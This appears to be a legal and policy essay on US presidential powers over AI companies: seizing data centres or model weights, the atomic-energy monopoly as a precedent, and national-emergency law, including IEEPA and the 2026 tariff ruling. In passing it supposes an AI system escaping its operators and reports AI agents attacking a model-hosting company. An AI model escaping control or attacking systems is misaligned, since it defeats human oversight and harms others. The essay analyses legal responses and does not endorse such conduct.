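The president's authority over data centres depends largely on which power he or she invokes. The device clause covers equipment that emits radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Computer chips emit radiation in that range, and the institute suggests that a data centre might meet the navigation test if it ran an AI system that could help people navigate. This reading is strained, because nobody navigates by a server's stray emissions, and Congress widened the clause in 1951 out of concern that an enemy might navigate by American radio signals.

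The wire clause is a better fit, because the act defines wire communication to include its facilities and apparatus. A data centre's fibre links and routers plausibly qualify, though the chips that run the model are harder to include. A president who closed the links would cut off remote customers, which may be all he wants after an AI-enabled attack. But the model could still run inside the building, and the government wouldn't have a copy of it. The clause also applies only in a war or threat of war, so an ordinary criminal attack wouldn't be enough.

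The traffic power could do damage less visibly. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania warns that a president could use it to prioritise other traffic and so slow the data centres behind platforms he considers hostile. The law would protect carriers that obeyed. The president has this power only during "the continuance of a war", and courts have never settled what that phrase means.

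### Seizing a data centre or a copy of the weights

Suppose a president orders officials to occupy an AI company's data centre, or to copy its model weights onto government machines. Jackson's categories would sort the likely legal grounds roughly like this:

| Order | Possible authority | Likely category | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a data centre after the company refuses a compulsory military order | Selective Service Act, whose seizure power is still in force | Authorised, if the act fits | It covers "articles or materials", and computing is a service |
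| Close a data centre's network links in wartime | Section 606 | Probably authorised | It gives no clear control over the computers |
| Copy the weights as "information" | Defense Production Act, section 705 | Disputed | The section is for gathering information to administer the act |
| Take either one without a statute | The Constitution alone | Opposed, or silent at best | The steel ruling |

A government lawyer might be most inventive about the third row, since model weights are a file of numbers and section 705 lets the president demand information. Ball and Frazier think that forcing a company to disclose a model doesn't fit neatly under any of the act's authorities. It would also be odd if Congress had dropped the power to requisition machinery but kept, under a heading about information, the power to take a company's most valuable asset.

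Without a statute, the president's chances would depend partly on the purpose of the seizure. If he wanted the model for the armed forces, he would be close to Truman's position, because Congress has legislated in detail on military supply and let the requisition power lapse. His lawyers would reply that a lapse isn't a refusal, but the detailed supply rules would still count against him. If instead an AI system had escaped its operators and he seized the data centre to stop it, he could argue more plausibly that Congress had never considered the problem. That would put him in the zone of twilight, where a real emergency helps his case.

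Frankfurter's open question suggests that a careful president would write such an order to expire within, say, 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it. A court might still strike the order down, but it would look much less like the open-ended power that worried Jackson.

### What the owner would receive

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Douglas stressed in the steel case that this applies even if the government holds a plant for only a week. He concluded from this that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

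Compensation for the use of a data centre is fairly easy to estimate. If 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, 90 days of government use would cost $432 million. Under section 606, an owner who rejected the government's figure would receive 75% of it and could sue for more.

Compensation would be harder to set for the takeover of a whole AI company. The railway formula, which averaged income over three past years, would badly underpay a company whose income doubles every year, and a company that had lost money in all three would get nothing. In 1918 Congress let the president agree to a different sum where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the average plainly unfair, and almost any AI company would claim that exception.

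If the government takes a copy of a model's weights, the company still has them but loses control over who else does. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that its value lies largely in the right to keep it from others. If the government kept its copy secret and used it only for its own work, a court might award something like a licence fee. If officials passed the copy to a rival contractor, the loss could approach the model's whole commercial value. A court would probably have to price the copy as of the day the government took it, before anyone knew whether it would leak.

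The government might owe nothing for stopping or destroying a model. Section 606 requires payment for "use or control" of a facility but doesn't mention payment for closing one. In a second 1952 case, the Supreme Court denied compensation to the oil company Caltex for facilities in Manila that the Army had blown up to keep them from Japanese forces. An administration that deleted a model's weights because foreign spies were about to take them would cite that case.

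### Returning a railway and returning a file

The government gave up control of the railways when it returned them to their owners. To give up control of an AI model, the government would have to delete its copies, including backups and any new models it had trained from the original or on its answers.

A court could order officials to delete everything and swear that they had done so. There is some precedent for this, though against companies. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Federal Trade Commission has reached settlements requiring companies to delete models they had trained on illegally collected data. But the commission can investigate a company it suspects of cheating, whereas an AI company couldn't search an intelligence agency's computers.

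In 1918 Congress was concerned about worn track and missing wagons, so it required the government to return the railways in good repair. That rule would not protect an AI company from a model's loss of value during a takeover. The weights don't wear out, so the company would get back a perfect file, but a frontier model can fall behind its rivals within months. If the government held the only working copy for 26 months, as long as it held the railways, the model would be nearly worthless when returned.

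The pressure to end the takeover would also be weaker. Burleson and McAdoo failed to get the longer federal control they wanted, partly because government control was visible. Callers complained about higher rates, and Congress had to vote money to cover the railways' losses. An agency's secret copy of a model would cost little to keep and would inconvenience almost nobody outside the company. The wartime atomic programme, which was also largely secret, did not go back to private hands when the war ended.

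If a government needs to take over a model, it could therefore keep the takeover reversible by running the model where it already is. Officials could occupy the data centre, leave the company's engineers in place, as Truman did with the steel managers, and forbid anyone to copy the weights off the site. When the takeover ended, the company would get back its building and the only copies of the weights. This wouldn't suit a military that wanted the model on its own classified machines, where versions of Claude already run. It would work much better in an emergency if the government wanted to stop a model or guard it.

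## Atomic energy as a wartime monopoly written into peacetime law

Unlike the railways and telephone networks that the government took over in the First World War, the atomic bomb had no earlier owner waiting to get it back. The Army had built the bomb plants in secret from 1942, in what became known as the Manhattan Project, and the government already held nearly everything in them. Rather than wind the programme down as a wartime measure, Congress made it a peacetime government monopoly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and part of that monopoly is still law.

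### The argument over the bill

Physicists started the secrecy themselves. In 1940 a group in the United States, urged on by the Hungarian émigré Leo Szilard, began withholding papers on nuclear fission so that German scientists couldn't use them. One paper reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, German scientists got the same measurement wrong, relied on heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov. According to a 1980 U.S. House report, he noticed in 1942 that the famous American names no longer appeared in journals, concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb.

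War Department lawyers drafted the first bill for peacetime control of atomic energy, which reached Congress in October 1945. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge led the opposition, arguing that the bill gave the military too much control and that its secrecy rules were too strict. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that promised free circulation of basic science and restricted only technical information.

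The scientists got a civilian commission but lost the argument over secrecy. Early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee also struggled to separate basic science from practical know-how, because the two ran into one another, as one witness put it, "in indescribable confusion". The committee gave up the distinction and changed the section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

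### What the government owned

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the government control of atomic energy without requiring a declared emergency or setting an end date. A five-member Atomic Energy Commission became the exclusive owner of every plant that could make enough fissile material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also owned all plutonium and enriched uranium, including any produced in future. Hospitals and researchers could use some but couldn't own it. A company that wanted to use atomic energy commercially couldn't get a licence until the commission had reported on that use to Congress and Congress had then been in session for 90 days.

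The act also banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or weapons, revoked existing ones in return for compensation, and required inventors to report such discoveries. The government had already made Manhattan Project staff sign over their inventions. It filed 25 patent applications and kept them in sealed packages for more than 30 years. Officials opened the packages in 1979, decided that all 25 applications still contained secret data, and abandoned them.

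The armed forces could object through a Military Liaison Committee, which could take any dispute to the secretaries of war and the navy, and through them to the president, whose decision was final. The commission could make bombs only with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. He could also order it to hand weapons over to the armed forces. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military held nearly every weapon from the Eisenhower administration onwards, but still needed presidential authority to use them. Civilians therefore lost physical control of the arsenal even though Congress did not substantially change that part of the law.

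On paper, the commission faced more oversight than the Commerce Department does under the 2018 export-control law, because courts could review the commission's decisions in the ordinary way. A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, handled every bill on the subject, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". But these 18 members knew far more than their colleagues, who had to vote on the committee's bills without seeing most of the evidence.

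### Secrets that nobody has to declare secret

Information normally becomes classified when an official decides it should be. The 1946 act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Officials call such information "born classified" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless the government releases it. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death.

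The words "all data" contain no exception for people outside the government. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had never worked on the bomb. In the autumn of 1945 they set out to show that any competent physicist could work out how it operated from pre-war papers and the government's own published history. They succeeded well enough to describe implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, when even the word was taboo among weapons workers.

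Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw that officials couldn't tell the physicists which sentences to cut without confirming that those sentences were right, so he advised the War Department to make no comment. The department pressed the physicists to drop the section anyway, and they agreed. The government declassified implosion in 1951, well after the Soviet Union had mastered it.

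Most of the publishers and companies the government approached later also gave in. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article about the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges at the commission's request. Only *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, made the government go to court. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after others published much the same information, so no higher court ruled on the policy.

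The Federation of American Scientists calls this power "constitutionally questionable". The government last used it on private work in 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes. Since 1998 the energy secretary or deputy secretary has had to make such decisions personally and in writing, so the rule is less automatic than its nickname suggests.

The government's power over Restricted Data could already apply to AI. If a chatbot combined published sources into a workable bomb design, as the Pennsylvania physicists did by hand, its answer would arguably be Restricted Data, regardless of who owned the model.

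### Which controls ended

By 1953 companies wanted to build reactors but couldn't without the commission's information. In February 1954 President Eisenhower told Congress that many of the restrictions were based on conditions in 1946 that had since changed, including the American monopoly on atomic weapons. Congress replaced the act that August. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, described the next big step, ending the requirement that the government own all the fuel.

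| Subject | Rule in 1946 | What Congress loosened | What still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | The government owns all of it | Private ownership, from 1964 | Licensing |
| Plants and reactors | Government ownership of major production plants; no commercial use without a report to Congress | Private reactors, from 1954; sale of the government's enrichment company, completed in 1998 | Licensing |
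| Patents | None for inventions useful only for weapons or producing fissile material | Ban narrowed to weapons, 1954 | The ban for weapons |
| Information | Restricted Data | Access for approved companies and an easier test for release, 1954 | Restricted Data, with almost the same definition |

Congress abolished the commission itself in 1975 and the joint committee two years later. Their successors inherited the secrecy rules.

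Restricted Data has lasted partly because it has no end date. The Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but Congress would have to pass a law to end Restricted Data, and few members have any reason to try.

Secrecy made the rules harder to challenge. People without clearance could say that the government was keeping too much secret, but they couldn't point to an example. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer, said the words "born classified" gave people in his job "unanswerable authority". The rules that were lifted were mostly those that stopped companies from making money. Those companies knew what they were missing, and no comparable lobby pushed to open up bomb physics.

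The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. This should have weakened the case for secrecy, since the main rival now knew how to build one, and it helped Eisenhower's argument on reactors. For weapons, though, the rivalry was a reason to keep the controls. I think the controls lasted more because of secrecy and the lack of an end date than because of the rivalry, since Restricted Data has remained in law for decades after the Soviet Union's collapse.

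Some permanent control made sense, since hardly anyone wants companies to own nuclear weapons. The cases that are harder to judge are those where rules meant for weapons affected much more, as when the four companies abandoned their centrifuge research.

### The case for a state AI project

People invoke the atomic precedent for two different purposes, one of which is to win the AI race. In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons cites a US congressional commission on China that in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

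Others want to take power away from the companies. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, points out that Amodei himself has compared the most powerful future models to weaponisable nuclear material. If that comparison is right, Daalder argues, it makes little sense to leave the technology almost unregulated. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes much further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies without paying for them.

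Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much depends on single individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and a handful of chief executives decide whether to release powerful models. But a state project would move decisions about releasing models to the president, who already decides on nuclear launches.

### Testing the comparison

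The 1946 act could make the government the owner of all plutonium because plutonium is hard to produce and officials can count it. Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian report on a *Foreign Affairs* article, notes that AI models can be copied, transferred and adapted. Legal title to a model's weights would be worth little if a copy were running in another country. AI chips are more like plutonium because they are scarcer and easier to count than models.

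Model weights are more like Restricted Data, and in one way they are easier to protect. Scientists argued in 1945 that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same laws of nature. Rivals can discover training methods in the same way, but nobody can deduce a particular set of weights from a textbook. A rival has to steal them or spend heavily to train its own model. However, stolen weights are a finished product, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium.

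The monopoly was cheap because in 1946 Congress mostly moved property from one part of the government to another. An owner who rejected the commission's price received half that amount at once and could sue for more. If the government took over Anthropic under the same formula, at its valuation of almost $2 trillion, it would pay nearly $1 trillion before a court reviewed the price.

Ackerman's proposal avoids the bill but not the Fifth Amendment, and the Defense Production Act no longer lets the president requisition property.

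The government could buy part of each company instead. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the largest ones. Adam Thierer rejects this too in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because he thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches succeed. The centrifuge episode partly supports his concern.

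People want to copy the Manhattan Project mainly because it succeeded, but its secrecy may have slowed it. Most scientists were told only what they needed for their own task. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that this had delayed the bomb by many months, because people who knew different parts of the answer weren't allowed to share them. He disliked the Army's rules and may have exaggerated, but a secret AI project would face the same problem while competing with companies whose researchers can talk to each other.

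According to the 1980 House report, atomic energy had no place in most Americans' daily lives in 1946, so a ban on commercial use took little away from them. People already use AI models at work and at home. If Congress applied the 1946 procedure to AI, every commercial use would need a report and a 90-day wait. Business pressure took eight years to loosen the atomic rules, but businesses would press for looser AI rules from the first day.

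Congress could try to monopolise only the dangerous part of AI. McMahon's committee tried something similar with atomic information and failed, and the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards showed that AI presents the same difficulty. A rule on uranium enrichment may be a better precedent. Researchers can work openly on most new enrichment methods until one shows a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of material, when it becomes secret. A similar threshold for AI models would need a reliable way to measure dangerous abilities, which is harder than measuring quantities of uranium. Users and outside testers often find out what a model can do only after its release.

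The November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* borrows from nuclear regulation but does not call for state ownership. It would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and put independent examiners inside the companies. This is much closer to the licensing system Congress began in 1954 than to the government monopoly of 1946, and it fits an industry that already has owners and customers.

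The best argument for a state AI project may be that it would be easier to stop. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a US national project would be very dangerous and unlikely to achieve its aims, but a halt might be simpler if fewer developers had to agree. The 1946 act let the president halt bomb production, which needed his consent every year. Presidents kept giving it, and by the late 1960s the United States had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads.

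## US national emergencies from the border wall to the 2025 tariffs

Congress voted to make the atomic monopoly permanent, but most US national emergencies last because the president renews them each year with a short notice and Congress does not end them. Two recent emergencies met resistance. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. In 2025 a few small businesses and twelve states sued over the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

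### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a special Senate committee set out to end the national emergency that Truman had declared over Korea in 1950, which was still in force. It found three others still in force. Roosevelt had declared one over the banking crisis of 1933, and Nixon had declared two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. The committee, co-chaired by Democrat Frank Church and Republican Charles Mathias, also searched federal law for powers that depended on an emergency and counted about 470 provisions. In principle, a president in 1973 could use some of them under the emergency declared in 1933.

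The National Emergencies Act, which President Ford signed in September 1976, cancelled the powers that rested on the old emergencies, after a two-year delay, and set rules for new ones. Besides the public declaration and the yearly renewal, it created three duties:

- The president must name the statutes whose powers he means to use. A declaration alone gives him nothing.
- He must report to Congress every six months on what the emergency costs.
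- Each house of Congress must meet within six months of a declaration, and every six months after that, to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

The National Emergencies Act requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, but Congress ignored this duty for more than forty years. Challengers to President Reagan's trade embargo on Nicaragua argued that the emergency behind it had lapsed because Congress had not met to consider a vote. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1987. It held that the duty exists so that members who want to end an emergency can force a vote, and that the emergency continues if nobody does.

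A 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI cites a count of 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the act, 65 of them based solely or mainly on IEEPA. Trump has declared more since then. Dozens remain in force, and most of them support sanctions. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis. Ending it would remove the legal basis for sanctions that most members of Congress want, so even members who dislike open-ended emergencies have a reason to leave each one in place.

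### How Congress lost its simple vote

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each house and no signature from the president. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot take legislative action without presenting it to the president. Congress amended the act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

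In 1974 an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had stayed in the United States after his visa ran out. The House of Representatives reversed that decision in 1975 by passing a resolution on its own, as a clause in immigration law allowed. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that a resolution changing a person's legal rights is legislation, so it must pass both houses and go to the president, who can veto it. Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that the ruling doomed nearly 200 other provisions that gave Congress similar powers.

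Section 606 of the Communications Act still lets Congress end some emergency powers by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. The National Emergencies Act had a similar clause until 1985, when Congress replaced it with one requiring a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Before that change, a president could keep an emergency going with the support of a majority in either house. Now, if every member votes, he needs only 146 of the 435 representatives or 34 of the 100 senators to sustain his veto.

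*Chadha*'s account of how the Constitution says laws are made is hard to fault. But Congress had already granted emergency powers on the understanding that a majority could take them back, and the ruling removed that condition. Courts generally struck out the legislative vetoes and left the rest of each statute in force, so the president kept the powers.

### The border wall, 2019

Trump wanted $5.7 billion for a border wall. Congress refused, and much of the government shut down for 35 days. In February 2019 Congress passed a bill that provided $1.375 billion for border barriers. Trump signed it on 15 February and declared a national emergency the same day. He told reporters that he didn't need to declare the emergency but wanted to build faster.

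The declaration allowed the administration to use a law that lets the defence secretary, in an emergency, spend unused military construction money on projects the armed forces need. The administration took $3.6 billion this way. It took another $2.5 billion from the Pentagon's anti-drug budget, which it could do without declaring an emergency. In Jackson's terms from the steel case, the president was close to his weakest position, because Congress had considered the wall and voted for less money than he wanted.

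Under the 1976 act, a resolution to end an emergency is privileged, so party leaders can't simply keep it off the floor. Members of Congress used this procedure in the spring of 2019 and again six months later.

| Date in 2019 | Vote | For | Against | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | House, to end the emergency | 245 | 182 | Majority |
| 14 March | Senate, to end the emergency | 59 | 41 | Majority |
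| 26 March | House, to override the veto | 248 | 181 | 286 |
| 25 September | Senate, to end the emergency | 54 | 41 | Majority |
| 27 September | House, to end the emergency | 236 | 174 | Majority |
| 17 October | Senate, to override the veto | 53 | 36 | 60 |

Under the original act, the emergency would have ended on 14 March, when twelve Republican senators voted against a president of their own party. The House later fell 38 votes short of overriding his veto.

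An appeals court ruled in October 2020 that using the construction money was unlawful, but higher courts had let work on the wall continue in the meantime. President Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, before the Supreme Court decided the question.

In April 2023 Congress voted to end the national emergency over COVID-19, the first emergency it had ended by vote under the act. Biden, who had already said he would end it in May, signed the resolution.

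Party leaders have also found a way to avoid the privileged vote. In March 2025 the House's Republican majority passed a rule under which the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days for resolutions to end the emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs. The National Emergencies Act sets its deadlines for a vote in calendar days, so the rule suspended them.

### The sum for the Congress elected in 2026

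Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. By 24 November 2026 they had won at least 259 House seats and Republicans at least 173, with three races undecided, two of which were heading to December runoffs, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Democrats won 56 Senate seats.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to override a veto, if everyone votes | 290 | 67 |
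| Democratic seats | 259 to 262 | 56 |
| Republican votes needed | 28 to 31 | 11 |
| Share of Republicans needed | About one in six | One in four |

The wall votes give some idea of how likely that is. If twelve Republican senators voted against the president again, as in March 2019, the Senate would reach 68 votes and override him. But the party had 53 senators then and will have 44. If the same proportion voted against him, that would be ten senators, and the Senate would fall one vote short. The House would be the bigger obstacle. Fourteen Republicans voted to override there in 2019, and the same number would bring the Democrats to between 273 and 276 votes.

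This assumes that no Democrat defects. With 259 seats, Democrats can lose 41 votes and still pass an ordinary bill, but to override a veto they need another Republican vote for every Democrat they lose.

Views on AI don't follow party lines as closely as views on the wall did. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites polling in which four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But he thinks Congress would find it pretty hard to override a veto of strong AI rules at today's level of concern, because Trump opposes binding regulation. He suggests adding AI provisions to bills that a president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. Congress could use the same method against an emergency, for example by forbidding spending to carry out a particular order.

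Wiblin guesses that getting a supermajority would take another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face hacks of 2026, when AI agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. He may be right about a bill that restricts AI companies. But such a shock would be less useful for getting Congress to restrain the president, because it would also be his reason for declaring the emergency, and members of both parties might welcome the declaration.

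### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Before 1977, presidents who wanted economic powers in peacetime relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law. A House committee complained that successive presidents had used its open-ended wording to turn it into something quite different from what Congress had intended. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) replaced it for peacetime use, keeping much of the old wording but requiring a newly declared emergency and a foreign threat.

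The foreign-threat requirement matters for AI because most of the leading developers are American. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in California, the threat would be domestic, so government lawyers would need a foreign connection, such as copies running on servers overseas or a hostile state trying to obtain the model. They could probably find one, but relying on it would affect what the government could order. IEEPA covers transactions and property in which a foreign country or national has some interest, so it fits an order to cut off foreign customers much better than an order to stop training.

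After meeting the requirement, the president can issue many kinds of order. Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs in the main clause, including "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of transaction they apply to, such as "use", "transfer" and "importation", which makes 99 possible actions.

Presidents have used IEEPA for AI in two main ways. One is the identity check on foreign cloud customers that Biden's 2023 AI order called for and the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. According to the Institute for Law & AI, American cloud providers would also have had to make sure foreign resellers ran the same checks, and to report any deal with a foreigner that could produce a powerful model useful for hacking. The concern was that a Chinese company that couldn't buy American chips could rent them. The proposal caused much less controversy than the order's reporting duty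 for AI developers, and the department hadn't finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

The other use was to restrict investment. In August 2023 Biden declared a new emergency over progress by "countries of concern", in practice China, in sensitive technologies that included AI. The Treasury then banned Americans from investing in certain Chinese AI companies, including those developing models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. In December 2025 Congress put a version of this programme into the annual defence act. It had similarly written export controls into law after 17 years of emergency renewals.

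The institute also describes a partial licensing system that a president could build on IEEPA. Foreign companies would have to meet safety and security requirements before selling AI services in the United States, and American developers would have to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The system would not cover domestic sales, but for a company with customers worldwide the difference might be small, as the global shutdown of Fable 5 showed.

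In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", trade in publications, films and other informational materials. Congress wanted to stop officials from blocking books and magazines from countries under sanctions.

The most relevant test came in 2020, when Trump used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the ban before it took full effect, partly because people use the app to exchange films, photographs and news, and IEEPA does not let the president regulate the import or export of such materials "directly or indirectly". The government replied that it was regulating business dealings, not videos, but this was a weak reply because the law also rules out indirect regulation. Congress later passed a law aimed at TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025.

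The TikTok rulings would help an AI company that claimed the exemption for its chatbot's answers. The argument is weaker for model weights, which are information in one sense, but people can't read them, and the institute notes in its discussion of free speech that they tell a computer what to do and communicate nothing to a person. The exemption also leaves out some items that export law controls for reasons such as preventing the spread of weapons. Officials could therefore try to weaken a company's defence under IEEPA by first putting its model on the export control list, although they might not need IEEPA then.

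### The tariffs of 2025

Soon after returning to office, Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and, in April 2025, over "large and persistent" trade deficits. He used IEEPA to impose tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports and at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He claimed the freedom to change rates within days. Less than a week after setting one of the tariffs on Chinese goods at 34%, he raised it to 84%, and the next day to 125%, which brought the total tariff on most Chinese goods to 145%. The government collected more than $200 billion in all, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

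The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that the government couldn't name a statute in which power to "regulate" includes power to tax. He added that the clause covers exports in the same words as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government's reading would have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional.

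The Court struck down the tariffs because of how the president used the emergency, not because a "persistent" trade deficit might seem the opposite of the "unusual and extraordinary threat" that IEEPA requires. It didn't decide the government's argument that courts can't review whether an emergency exists at all.

The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it. Roberts pointed out that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's half century, and he cited the government's own claims about the stakes, including trade deals that could be worth $15 trillion. The government wanted an exception for emergency laws. Roberts wrote that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine" and that the Court had refused one in 2023, when it rejected Biden's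 use of an emergency law to cancel $430 billion of student debt.

Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the law gave the same answer. She noted that the clause covers 99 actions and that, apart from the one in dispute, none of them raises money. Gorsuch and Barrett both joined Roberts but disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch thinks it requires Congress to speak clearly. Barrett sees it as a way to find the most natural reading of a law in context, and she wrote that the Court had not yet adopted anything stricter.

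Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs the way it does at home.

Only three of the nine justices used the major questions doctrine to strike down the tariffs, although the tariffs rested on one of the largest claims of presidential power to reach the Court. According to The Regulatory Review, the doctrine now looks more tenuous. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) considers its future far from settled.

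For AI, the result depends heavily on the order. Suppose a president used IEEPA for each of these:

1. **Suspending foreign accounts after an attack.** This is a plain use of the verb "prohibit" on transactions with foreigners. The tariff ruling hardly touches it, and the exemption for information would be the company's main defence.
2. **Charging a fee on every foreign query to an American model.** The fee would raise money for the Treasury, and six justices have just held that IEEPA contains no such power.
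3. **Forbidding American companies to train models above a certain size, because foreign spies might steal them.** The government could point to foreign shareholders or customers as the foreign "interest" in the property. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably look for clearer permission from Congress. Kavanaugh and the other dissenters might treat it as a matter of national security and be more receptive.

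On the third order, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson could be decisive. Gorsuch criticised them for reading broad wording generously in earlier cases, when it supported a vaccine mandate and limits on power plants. Kagan replied that her method favours officials in some cases and not in others, because Congress delegates power in many different ways. An order to stop training would restrict the use of property, a power that IEEPA does list, so the argument that defeated the tariffs would help an AI company less than it first appears to.

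### What the president did next

Trump responded to the ruling with an executive order that ended the collection of tariffs under IEEPA, according to *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The same day, he announced a 10% surcharge on most imports under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which addresses balance-of-payments problems. He could also keep the many tariffs he had imposed under other trade laws, including some on Chinese goods that the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists.

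Section 122 limits a surcharge to 15%, and the surcharge expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it. Under IEEPA, Trump had claimed the power to impose tariffs on any product, at any rate and for any length of time, and Congress could have stopped him only with enough votes to override a veto.

The companies that sued waited more than ten months after the April announcement for a final ruling. The majority did not discuss how the government should return the tariff money. The emergencies remained in effect because the Court ruled only on the tariffs.

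### Senator Sanders declares an emergency

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech changed no law, and no vote followed. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Congress as a whole can also declare one by passing a law, and a few powers, such as calling up all the military reserves, require Congress to declare either an emergency or war.

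Sanders was asking for ordinary legislation. His bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to his *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Companies that violated the law could be broken up and their executives imprisoned for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill had been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when his side will control which bills get a vote.

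A formal declaration by the president would not do much of what Sanders wants. IEEPA would be a poor fit because he is worried about lost jobs and about American companies building machines that nobody can control, and neither threat comes mainly from abroad. An emergency would also let Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI, choose the measures. Sanders proposes a permanent prohibition, but the next president could end an emergency on their first day. Like any other measure that Trump dislikes, his bill would need 28 to 31 Republican votes in the House and eleven in the Senate.

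The speech may matter more as preparation. Wiblin expects campaigners to rally around the simple message "ban superintelligence" after the next serious incident, and Sanders will already have a bill with that name.

### Emergencies that expire unless Congress approves

Several members of Congress want to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless both houses vote to keep it. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the best-known version, the ARTICLE ONE Act, in March 2019, while the Senate was dealing with the border wall. Under the act, a new emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and would need approval again each year. The Democratic-controlled House passed a similar provision in 2021 as part of a larger bill on presidential power. Neither became law.

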